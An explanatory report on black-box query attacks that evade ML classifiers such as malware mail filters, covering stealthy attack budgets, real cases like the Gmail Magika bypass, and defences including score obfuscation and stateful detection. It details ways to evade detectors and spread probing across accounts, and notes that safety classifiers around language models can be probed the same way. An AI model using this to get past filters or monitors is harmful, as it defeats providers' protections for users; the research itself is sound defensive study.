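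Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with a single egg has to try every floor from the bottom up, but a second egg greatly reduces the number of drops needed. In the mail example, the attacker can move about 32 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then return to the last safe point and continue one step at a time. This takes at most about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

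The trick works only for measuring distances. Under the ℓ₂ limit, HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries to check which side of the boundary random nearby points fall on, and about half of those points will be flagged whatever the attacker does. OPT, which is older and needs more queries overall, uses 98% of them to measure distances. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore improved OPT the most, reducing its flagged queries 7.3-fold, from 4,975 to 686. They also gave HopSkipJump OPT's method of estimating slopes, which cut HopSkipJump's flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the task.

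The 7.3-fold figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the original OPT needed so many flagged queries. The new OPT needs only 1.4 times fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump. It also sends 352 times as many unflagged queries as the original OPT, and the new HopSkipJump sends about 1,400 times as many as its original version on ImageNet.

The results for RayS are more convincing. A stealthy version cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but increased unflagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Another version used the two-stage search and stopped measuring as soon as a direction was clearly better than the last. It cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged queries by 8%, so it is cheaper than the original whatever each type of query costs.

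### What this means in accounts

If the mail provider closes an account after 10 flagged queries, an attack that needs 1,000 flagged queries uses up 100 accounts. A 7.3-fold reduction leaves about 137 flagged queries, which use up 14 accounts.

Counting the unflagged queries can reverse the result. In the original OPT attack, 1,000 flagged queries come with about 956 unflagged ones. The stealthy attack makes 352 times as many unflagged queries, or about 336,000. If each account may send 1,000 files a day, finishing within a day takes 337 accounts, over three times as many as the original attack needs. An attacker could instead use 14 accounts and finish in about 24 days. But the provider installs new weights every week, so by then it would have replaced the model three times, and the decision boundary might have moved.

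*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) raises this objection with figures from the social network X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day. It says that stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and uses one million in its example. If X suspends an account after 10 violations, the attacker loses 10 accounts to the hundred flagged queries but needs about 400 to send the million unflagged ones, assuming they open a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit.

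Measurements by Debenedetti and colleagues imply a lower ratio of unflagged to flagged queries. On ImageNet, their version of HopSkipJump sends roughly 1.1 million unflagged queries and 610 flagged ones, or fewer than 200,000 unflagged queries per hundred flagged. Sending that many in a day would still take about 77 accounts at X's daily limit, so the objection holds.

#### A price for each kind of query

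Salmani and colleagues define the cost of an attack as

total cost = c\* · N_flagged + N_unflagged,

where c\* is the cost of a flagged query if an unflagged one costs 1. Ordinary attacks implicitly assume that c\* = 1, and stealthy attacks that it is infinite. In the notation of Debenedetti and colleagues, c\* equals 1 + c_flagged/c₀, because a flagged query also incurs the basic cost.

Applying this formula to the ImageNet results shows how the ranking changes. HopSkipJump needs 953 flagged and about 800 unflagged queries, while the stealthy version of OPT needs 686 flagged and about 1.67 million unflagged queries.

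| Cost of a flagged query, c\* | HopSkipJump | Stealthy OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,752 | 1.67 million |
| 1,000 | 0.95 million | 2.36 million |
| 10,000 | 9.53 million | 8.53 million |

The two costs are equal when c\* is about 6,300. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the published rules of Facebook and X in 2023 that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one, so either attack could be cheaper. Their estimate is rough. X did not say how many violations lead to suspension, so Debenedetti and colleagues guessed 5 to 10. Facebook blocked posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, so an attacker willing to wait would not need to replace an account immediately.

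#### Designing an attack for a given price

Salmani and colleagues changed two parts of existing attacks to take c\* into account. The first is the search along a line. The attacker tests a point that divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 : c\*, with the short part on the harmless side. If c\* = 9, the first query is one tenth of the way from the harmless file to the malware. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the filter blocks this query one time in ten, so the attacker expects to spend as much on blocked files as on delivered ones. With c\* = 1 the point is the midpoint, as in ordinary binary search, and with an infinite c\* the method becomes the step-by-step search of the stealthy attacks. In a test with c\* = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this search.

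The second change is to the random points that HopSkipJump uses to estimate the slope of the boundary. The attacker moves the centre of these points slightly to the harmless side of the boundary, so that the filter blocks fewer of them, and gives the rarer blocked points more weight. If the filter delivers 90% of the points, each blocked one counts nine times as much as a delivered one. The attacker can therefore keep HopSkipJump's efficient method of estimating the slope, which Debenedetti and colleagues had replaced with OPT's.

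The gains are large when flagged queries are expensive. Salmani and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, with 500 ImageNet photographs, c\* = 1,000 and a budget of 250,000, which allows at most 250 flagged queries. At the mail provider, that many would use up 25 accounts. Adapting the attacks reduced the median ℓ₂ distance from 22.46 to 10.74 for HopSkipJump, and from 9.83 to 4.35 for GeoDA, another label-only attack. On ResNet-50, all four adapted attacks also found smaller changes than the stealthy HopSkipJump at the same cost, with c\* at 10,000 and at 100,000. They also did so when only flagged queries were counted, which is the measure the stealthy attack was built for.

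Adapting an attack helps less when c\* is low. At c\* = 5 and a budget of 15,000, the adapted version of the CGBA attack did slightly worse than the original on both vision transformers tested, with median distances of 2.5 versus 2.1 on one and 1.9 versus 1.6 on the other. The method also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the point under test, and the attacker needs at least a rough idea of c\*. An outsider may not learn how many blocked files the mail provider tolerates until it closes the first account.

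### Is there a minimum number of queries?

These counts are for particular attacks, and a better attack might need fewer. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a minimum number of queries that applies to every attack. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the kind of data, the correct answers and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After making yes-or-no queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering every possible input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule.

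Their lower bound depends on how unpredictable the trained model is. Let s be the largest share of possible models against which any single rule succeeds, and κ the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. The attacker then needs at least

log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries. The reason is that q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases, so the attacker can choose between at most 2^q rules, each of which works against a share s of the models or less. If the best rule works against one model in a million and κ is 0.01, the minimum is 20 queries. To get a large minimum, a defender needs a model whose errors are extremely hard to guess in advance.

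Głuch and Urbanke found two artificial tasks where an attack needs at least a substantial number of queries. In the first, the data lie on two parallel lines in a plane, and the classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training example. The number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training examples, because what an attacker learns about the boundary in one place reveals almost nothing about it elsewhere. In the second, the data lie on two spheres, one inside the other, and the classifier is a simple network that uses squares of its inputs. The number of queries must then grow in proportion to the number of features. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks may be much less secure against query attacks than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

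These results offer the mail provider little reassurance, because they concern an attacker who wants a rule for all inputs. Someone with a single piece of malware may need far fewer queries, as the four-query attack on the two-feature filter shows. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses an even more demanding definition, in which the attacker must find an adversarial example for every input in a set that has one. The bound by Głuch and Urbanke also counts all queries alike, so it gives no minimum for the number that must be flagged. The step-by-step search can locate a boundary very precisely with only one flagged query.

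## Do these attacks work against systems in real use?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted laboratory models. Evidence about systems in real use comes from researchers who attack live services, researchers who obtain a production model and attack it on their own computers, and criminals who get past a filter. An attack on a copy shows only that the model has a weakness, whereas an attack on a live service must also work against the rest of the system. Criminal cases show that someone found evasion worth the effort, but they rarely reveal how the criminals found the input that worked.

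### Live services

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and a smaller company, MetaMind. For each service, they trained a surrogate model on the labels the service gave to artificial inputs, then used the surrogate to make adversarial examples. According to their paper, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of these examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

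The attackers saw only labels, as many real outsiders would, but the targets were less realistic because the researchers had created the models for their own accounts and nobody depended on them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), from the same group, describes the attack on Amazon, in which the researchers uploaded training data, kept the default settings and requested labels through the ordinary programming interface. They later learned from Amazon's documentation that the service trained a logistic regression, the same simple type of model as the two-feature mail filter. Their experiments had already shown that such models are extremely vulnerable to examples from a similar surrogate. The researchers told all three companies about the attacks, but Amazon, at least, probably had no single bug to fix, because the weakness came from a standard type of model.

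A later case is much closer to the mail filter. Proofpoint, an email security company, wrote its model's scores into the headers of the messages it scanned, so attackers who should have seen only whether a message was blocked or delivered could also see its score. As Eykholt and colleagues recount, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security sent the service a large number of emails, trained a surrogate model on the scores and used it to design messages that evaded the real model. The case became CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

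Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, list Proofpoint among the companies that took remedial action after researchers reported a problem, but don't describe the action. They consider the remaining risk low because the researchers had not attacked several other parts of Proofpoint's detection system. The obvious remedy, leaving the scores out of the headers, would slow the attack, but a sender with a mailbox behind the filter could still see which messages arrived.

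### Production models on the attacker's own computer

The antivirus company Cylance sold its product to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and take it apart. In 2019, researchers did this and worked out the contents of a whitelist that the company had added to prevent false positives. When they inserted strings associated with the whitelist into malicious files, the product classified the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues point out that the researchers had rediscovered the good-word attack on spam filters. The researchers did not need to query a remote service, and the company could not watch them work. Cylance's fix reportedly included a more robust model, which Raff and colleagues regard as one of the few workable remedies for software that customers can examine at home.

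Kaspersky, another antivirus company, ran a similar test on its own malware detector. Its researchers imagined a cloud service in which the user's computer extracts features from a file and uploads only those, and the service returns "malicious" or "harmless". They trained a surrogate model on these labels and used it to produce samples that evaded the detector. Companies can also expose a model by accident. Researchers at the security firm SpiderSilk found source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a misconfigured server. A malicious visitor could have downloaded model information and prepared an attack offline.

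### The file router in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., October 2025) describes how the researchers sent a malicious attachment through Gmail. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

Gmail first runs a fast scan of each attachment for known malware. If the scan finds nothing, a set of routers identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. One of these routers is Magika, a neural network that reads only the first 512 bytes of each file, the last 512 and 512 from the middle. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, not the malware scanners. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

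Weaknesses of this kind may be common. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of machine-learning systems at Microsoft with millions of users. The researchers had full access to the systems and found that vulnerabilities often lay in the code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not remove these vulnerabilities.

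Google had published the code and weights of Magika, its file-type classifier, and Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same weights. They sent several samples through Gmail and saw similar behaviour, so they could treat the attack as white-box. Their method uses the gradient to find the bytes that affect Magika's output most, tries new values for them, keeps the change that disrupts the classification most, and repeats. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of them.

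That test allowed the attack to change any byte, so many of the altered files might not have opened. A second test covered seven common formats and changed only bytes that the format leaves free, such as comments in a PDF and file names inside a ZIP archive. Magika eventually misclassified every file, and 90% of the attacks succeeded with at most 13 changed bytes. Office documents needed the most changes.

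These rates are for Magika alone. To test the whole of Gmail, Nasr and colleagues used a single malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise. They also altered it to mislead simpler file-type detectors, and removed the ".pdf" ending because Gmail seemed to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts, and it still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. On some other systems, the recipient would have to restore the ending or open the file another way. This single test shows that the attack is possible, but doesn't measure how often it would work.

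#### The defence that Gmail adopted

Google had already published the weights, so Nasr and colleagues tried to make the production model different enough that the public one would no longer help an attacker. They assumed the attacker knew the training method and could train surrogate models on similar data.

| How the production model differs | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starting point in training | Trains one surrogate | 35% success with 10 changed bytes; more surrogates bring the rate close to that of a direct attack |
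| Reads slightly different parts of the file | Trains up to 4,096 surrogates that read different parts | Over 90% success |
| Training on adversarial examples | Changes more bytes than the training examples did | Nearly 100% success |
| Scrambles its input with a secret key | Trains 512 surrogates with different keys | 20% success with 50 changed bytes |

Training on adversarial examples also reduced accuracy on ordinary files. It fell from 99% to 97% when the examples had up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had up to 15.

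Gmail adopted the secret key. The defended router divides its input into blocks of 16 bytes and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block before the neural network reads it. Changing one byte of the file changes several of the network's inputs in ways an attacker without the key can't predict. Identical blocks still produce identical results, so a network trained on scrambled files can learn to recognise their types. Nasr and colleagues used only one round, rather than the ten or more in full AES, because accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds. The encryption adds less than a microsecond per file.

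The defence is weaker than the 50-byte figure suggests. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a malware author has little reason to limit the number of changes, and that most common formats have room for over 1,000 free bytes among the first 2,048. Even random edits sometimes fool the defended model if they change enough bytes. A large search with queries could also get past the defence. The defence does remove most of the advantage of having the public weights, which leaves an outsider with the slower methods. An insider who can read both the production weights and the key still has white-box access.

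### Whether altered inputs pass unnoticed

An input that fools the model can still fail in use if the system changes it before it reaches the model or if someone notices it. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested image attacks for both problems. They compared their own attack, ECLIPSE, with Square Attack, SimBA and SimBA-DCT. SimBA tries small steps along a fixed set of directions, and SimBA-DCT does the same with wave patterns. ECLIPSE estimates slopes for a sample of pixels and blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together.

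All four attacks use scores, which Panebianco and colleagues consider realistic because commercial image services often return scores for the top few classes. However, they tested the attacks on a laboratory model, not on one of those services. The attacks altered pictures of cats until the model classified them as dogs, and could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range.

Panebianco and colleagues then saved the altered pictures as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, and measured how far the score for "dog" fell. They also trained a detector for each attack to tell altered pictures from originals by their frequency patterns. The table's last column shows how often each detector would rank a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random original. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

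| Attack | Median fall in score after JPEG | Pictures whose score fell by less than 0.05 | Detector's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 18.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.50 | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Square Attack | 0.50 | 15.3% | 0.96 |

ECLIPSE stops when the score for the target class passes 0.5. If the other attacks stopped at about the same point, a drop of 0.5 would have erased nearly all of their gains. ECLIPSE and Square Attack probably did better because they change larger patches, which compression is less likely to smooth away.

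Square Attack needed fewer queries than SimBA or ECLIPSE, but its finished images were the easiest to detect. The 127 people surveyed found SimBA-DCT's changes hard to see and those of SimBA and Square Attack much more obvious. None of the three older attacks did well on every test, so a low query count in the laboratory can make an attack look better than it is.

The detection results also have limits. Each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, which a real provider might not have. It examined only finished images, so it could not have detected the search that produced them. JPEG compression hardly matters for the mail filter because mail systems usually deliver attachments unchanged, but a second classifier could serve the same purpose as the detector.

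### Criminals and simple tricks

Spammers have been trying to evade classifiers since at least 2003, but there is much less evidence that criminals use the algorithms from research papers.

One of the largest known cases involved China's tax system, which used facial recognition to confirm people's identities. In 2018, two fraudsters used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs into moving faces. They fed these to the face check through a modified phone that bypassed the camera, then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues note that the face check seems to have allowed unlimited attempts without penalty. They consider the attack closer to brute force than to a sophisticated attack, but still count it as a real case of evasion. According to Raff and colleagues, the tax office could have prevented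 much of the fraud by using fingerprints, or better still by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

In a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a larger collection of inputs, web pages from a commercial phishing detector. According to Eykholt and colleagues' summary, a few of the pages seemed to be built to evade the detector, and none of them used a known adversarial attack. Their makers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words.

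These pages show which tricks criminals used, but not how they found them. A criminal might have blurred a logo once and been lucky, or tried fifty versions and kept the one the detector missed. The finished page would look the same either way. Only a record of earlier attempts could distinguish the two cases, and that record would be hard to put together if the criminal used a different account for each version.

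### The dispute over practical importance

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that query attacks matter little in practice against detectors that watch a company's network traffic, because an outsider sees neither the detector's scores nor its decisions and so has nothing to guide a search. They consider it more practical to change the traffic blindly or to transfer attacks from a surrogate trained on similar data, although blind changes give inconsistent results. Their experiments also suggest that frequent retraining weakens attacks even when the new training data contain no adversarial examples. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they cite Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using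 gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

Anyone with a mailbox at the provider can see which files arrive, so the argument about hidden outputs doesn't apply to the mail filter. The argument about retraining still does, because the provider installs new weights every week.

#### When a robust model pays

Raff and colleagues make a broader economic argument. Most companies, they say, should spend their money on ordinary security measures before they build robust models, which are models trained to resist adversarial examples. They compare the expected cost of errors for the two kinds of model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every adversarial input fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets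 adversarial inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = (1 − A + z)[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = pA. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and one input in a hundred adversarial, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. This threshold doesn't account for training, which can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

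The conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does compared with an ordinary error, and Raff and colleagues say that treating the two as equal is unrealistic. If an attack does ten times as much harm, then by the same equation the robust model needs only about 86% accuracy. If it does a hundred times as much, 47% is enough. But attacks may also be much rarer. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm, the required accuracy rises back to about 94.1%. A mail provider therefore needs at least a rough estimate of both the relative harm and the share of inputs that are attacks, and the share is harder to learn.

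Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand. If analysts thoroughly examine 3,000 random attachments and find no adversarial ones, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attachments are adversarial. Showing that fewer than 0.01% are would take about 30,000 attachments.

Their position is less dismissive than their paper's title suggests. They rate evasion by outsiders with little or partial knowledge as realistic, although they cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. They also recommend robust models for the highest-risk systems of governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They do call white-box attacks impractical, because someone who can steal the weights usually has an easier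 way to do harm. Malware authors, for instance, can hide a program's contents with ready-made "packing" tools.

Magika is a counterexample to that last claim. Its weights were free to download, and Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading the router was much easier than disguising malware from the specialised scanners. They present it as a case where using gradients was the easier option for a real attacker, although they are the only people known to have done so.

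#### Trial and error also counts

Query attacks don't require gradients, so whether an attacker computes them is a poor test of whether such attacks happen. Square Attack and EvadeML both work without gradients. A spammer who mails ten versions of a message to a test account and sends out the one that arrives is also carrying out a crude label-only attack. The count of real incidents depends on whether such cases are included. Raff and colleagues took most of their examples from a public collection of case studies but left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, so their survey could not show how common manual probing is.

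Evtimov and colleagues found that unsophisticated attacks on deployed systems were more likely than carefully computed ones, and just as hard to defend against. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. If that is typical, most successful evasions of a complex system involve some trial and error. Any user can probe the safety classifiers around language models in the same way, by sending inputs and seeing the outcome.

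Successful attacks may also go unreported. A criminal who gets malware past a mail filter has no reason to publish the method, and the provider may never learn that it delivered the file. The cases on record are therefore mostly those that researchers disclosed. Known attacks could be a small part of the total, but there would also be few reports if few criminals tried these attacks.

Counting trial and error as an attack makes the threat look more common, but it adds little to the case for robust models. Robust training usually protects against small changes of a particular kind, while a criminal can crop a picture, rewrite a document or start again with a different file. Evtimov and colleagues say that the known defences give no guarantee against the attacks that deployed systems are most likely to face.

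None of the incidents above involved an AI agent, and probing doesn't need one. EvadeML had automated it by 2016. But a person had to set EvadeML up for PDF files, and Nasr and colleagues had to write a separate procedure for each file format so that their changes would not break the file. An agent that can read a format's specification and write working code could plausibly do this preparation, so it would take less work to attack unusual formats or adapt when a provider changes its filter. The provider would still see as many blocked files, unless the agent also found an attack that needed fewer.

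## Can the operator notice the probing or make it fail?

An operator that runs a classifier on its own servers decides what each query returns and can record every query. The mail provider can therefore return less information, return misleading scores, or search its log for signs of an attack in progress. It can also train a filter that is harder to fool. Each of these defences has some drawback for ordinary users, and several that did well in their first tests did much worse against attacks designed to defeat them.

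### Returning less

The simplest defence is to stop returning scores, which made the attack by Ilyas and colleagues take over 200 times as many queries. But RayS needs only labels, and half of its attempts on ImageNet succeeded within 328 queries. The provider can't hide the label too. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) give spam filters as an example of a system whose users see only the classifier's decision, which is enough for a label-only attack. Hiding scores would also prevent business customers from setting their own thresholds or checking the most doubtful files first.

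Rounding the scores offers only partial protection, because an attacker can make larger changes. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise, but the two-feature mail filter suggests that it isn't so easy. With scores rounded to one decimal, the attacker's small nudges fail because 0.881, 0.900 and 0.891 all come back as 0.9. If the attacker instead lowers each feature in turn by 0.5, the rounded scores are 0.7 and 0.8. These falls of 0.2 and 0.1 give exactly the right direction, still with three queries. The numbers in this example happen to work out neatly, but attacks such as Square Attack make large changes anyway.

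### Misleading the search

Noise makes the scores of two similar files hard to compare. In the two-feature filter, raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.010. If the provider adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score, an attacker who compares two scores gets the direction of the change right only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 scores for each file reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.005 and raises the attacker's accuracy to about 92%. The attack therefore still works, but it needs up to 100 times as many queries.

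Some defences add the noise to the input instead, which can change the decision as well as the score. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the stronger of two noise levels caused errors on 2.5% to 4.3% of images that the models otherwise classified correctly. A provider can avoid these errors by making its decision first and changing only the score it returns.

A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, does this without noise. It divides the possible values of the margin loss L into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one:

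D(L) = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L.

Here D(L) is the loss the attacker sees, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose τ = 1 and the attacker improves a file so that its true loss falls from 2.47 to 2.31. The loss they see rises from 2.53 to 2.69, so they discard the better file. The attacker can get around this by keeping changes that seem to increase the loss. Fu and colleagues tested an attack that switches direction whenever it stops making progress. It reduced the accuracy of an AAA-protected RegNet-Y network to 17.5%, compared with 79.9% under the ordinary attack. With a later version of AAA, which replaces the straight lines with waves, accuracy was 41.5% under the switching attack and 61.7% under the ordinary one.

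#### Dashed Line Defense

Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues published in February 2026, is meant to mislead an attacker in both directions. Let b = τ⌊L/τ⌋ be the bottom of the current interval and r = (L − b)/τ the position within it, from 0 to 1. The defence returns

D(L) = b + τ[h + (1 − h)r] if r is in S, and D(L) = b + τ[h − hr] otherwise.

In the main tests, h was 0.3 and S consisted of alternating bands, each 2% of the interval wide. A better file gets a lower loss within the bands but a higher loss between them, and the attacker can't tell which case applies.

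With τ = 1, a file with a true loss of 2.47 falls between two bands, and the defence returns 2.16. Better files at 2.31 and 2.29 come back as 2.21 and 2.50. Both look worse, so an ordinary search gets stuck. An attacker who reverses direction runs into the same problem when the search enters a band. The returned loss never leaves its interval, so the decision stays the same. (The loss here comes from the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities, which is why it can exceed 1.)

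Fu and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended networks classified correctly, with ε = 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries per photograph. Besides the direction-switching attack, they tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, though less often as the search goes on. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks for one of the networks, WideResNet-50.

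| Defence | Ordinary attack | Switching direction | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| Stronger input noise | 53.3% | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| AAA, straight lines | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| AAA, waves | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case accuracy, at 60.9%. But this version of simulated annealing is a poor attack even without a defence, leaving the network with 58.1% accuracy. The defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 41.9% to 39.1%. A more efficient version of annealing might therefore do considerably more damage than the table shows.

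Fu and colleagues also proved a limit for a randomised version of the defence. An ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋,

where p is the chance that the defence uses the first formula and ε is now a bound on how much one step can change the loss. If p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 1, the limit is about 3%, no matter how many queries the attacker sends. In the tests, the ordinary attack still fooled the randomised version on almost 30% of images, presumably because Square Attack's early steps change the loss by much more than that.

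#### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues published another defence, Gradient Confusion, in October 2026. It chooses the returned probabilities so that the slope the attacker measures points away from the true one. If f is the true margin loss and f̃ the one the attacker sees, the defence tries to

minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ,

where y holds the true probabilities, ỹ the returned ones, and the second condition limits the total change across all classes. The product is negative when following the false slope would take the attacker the wrong way.

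The exact problem is circular because the false slope depends on how the defence will answer nearby queries. Javeri and colleagues therefore approximate the false slope with the model's own slopes and solve the simpler problem numerically. They then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and restore the original top class if it has changed. The calculation adds about 15% to the time per answer. The next table shows how often two attacks succeeded within 1,000 queries against a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10.

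| Defence | Square Attack (ℓ∞) | SignAttack (ℓ∞) | Accuracy lost on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | – |
| Input noise | 80.5% | 66.5% | 1% |
| Output noise | 64.1% | 38.8% | 0.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 21.1% | 0% |
| AAA, waves | 43.4% | 32.1% | 0.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0% |

Gradient Confusion did not win everywhere. On a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded against it 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for AAA.

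Javeri and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the transformer, one that averages ten answers and one that reverses direction when it stalls. The better of the two succeeded 30.1% of the time against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against random logit scaling and 40.5% against AAA. The ordinary attack succeeded 33.8% of the time against Gradient Confusion, so neither adaptive attack was the strongest available against that defence. Averaging could hardly have helped, because Gradient Confusion always gives the same answer to the same query.

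The misdirection is also fairly mild, so on average the defence slows the search but doesn't reverse it. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the false slope was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. According to the theory in the same paper, this makes a random search wrongly accept or reject about 15% of changes when the steps are very small. An attacker who takes a small step 28 degrees off course still gets 88% of the possible improvement.

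The defence makes the scores less accurate for customers who use them. On ImageNet, the average total change to the scores was 0.58, which exceeded the intended limit of 0.5 set by ξ and was more than any of the other defences caused. In a two-class filter, a total change of that size could turn a score of 0.95 into 0.66. The defence would also have fewer ways to alter the scores there, because the two probabilities must add up to 1, so changing one determines the other.

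### Hardening the model

Changing the returned scores does nothing against label-only attacks, because the decision boundary stays where it was. Adversarial training changes the boundary. Instead of fitting the model to the training examples as they are, it looks for weights θ that minimise

the average over (x, y) of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ℓ measures how wrong the answer is. For each example the algorithm finds the change δ that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to cope with it. The benefit can be large, as GuidedRay's low success rate against adversarially trained models showed.

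The two-feature filter shows the loss of accuracy. Suppose the provider wants every file it now blocks to stay blocked after any change of up to 0.3. If the weights stay the same, the provider has to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.34, so that the filter also blocks everything within 0.3 of the current boundary on the harmless side. Every invoice that scores between 0.34 and 0.5 then becomes a false positive. Training can also change the weights, which may reduce the loss but often doesn't remove it. Gmail's file router, Magika, lost at least two percentage points of accuracy, which at 10 million files a day would mean at least 200,000 extra errors daily.

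The best way round the defence is to make a change that the training did not cover, as the attacks on the hardened Magika did. Fu and colleagues list poor performance against unfamiliar attacks as one drawback of adversarial training. This drawback matters more for a mail filter than for an image classifier, because malware authors needn't keep their changes small.

### Remembering queries

A query attack usually sends many similar inputs, so stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019 and built a detector for images. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, which are similar for rotated, cropped or brightened copies. The detector then calculates the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If this distance is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the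 operator closes the account. The operator can also wait for a random number of further queries before closing the account, so that the attacker doesn't learn which query triggered the alarm.

One study tested a detector that compares each query with earlier ones, using two label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 model. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 alarms, while the attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, which is close to the detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attacks still succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account at every alarm would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

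Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by rotating, brightening or otherwise altering each picture before sending it. Every version of this attack still caused at least 100 alarms on average. The detector can't flag an attacker who does the whole search on a surrogate model and sends only the finished file.

#### Attackers with many accounts

An attacker can also spread the queries across several accounts. If each account can send 50 queries before the first alarm, an attack that needs 328 queries takes seven accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account requires a resource such as a valid credit card or phone number. If attackers can open accounts without limit, a detector that checks each account separately is of little use.

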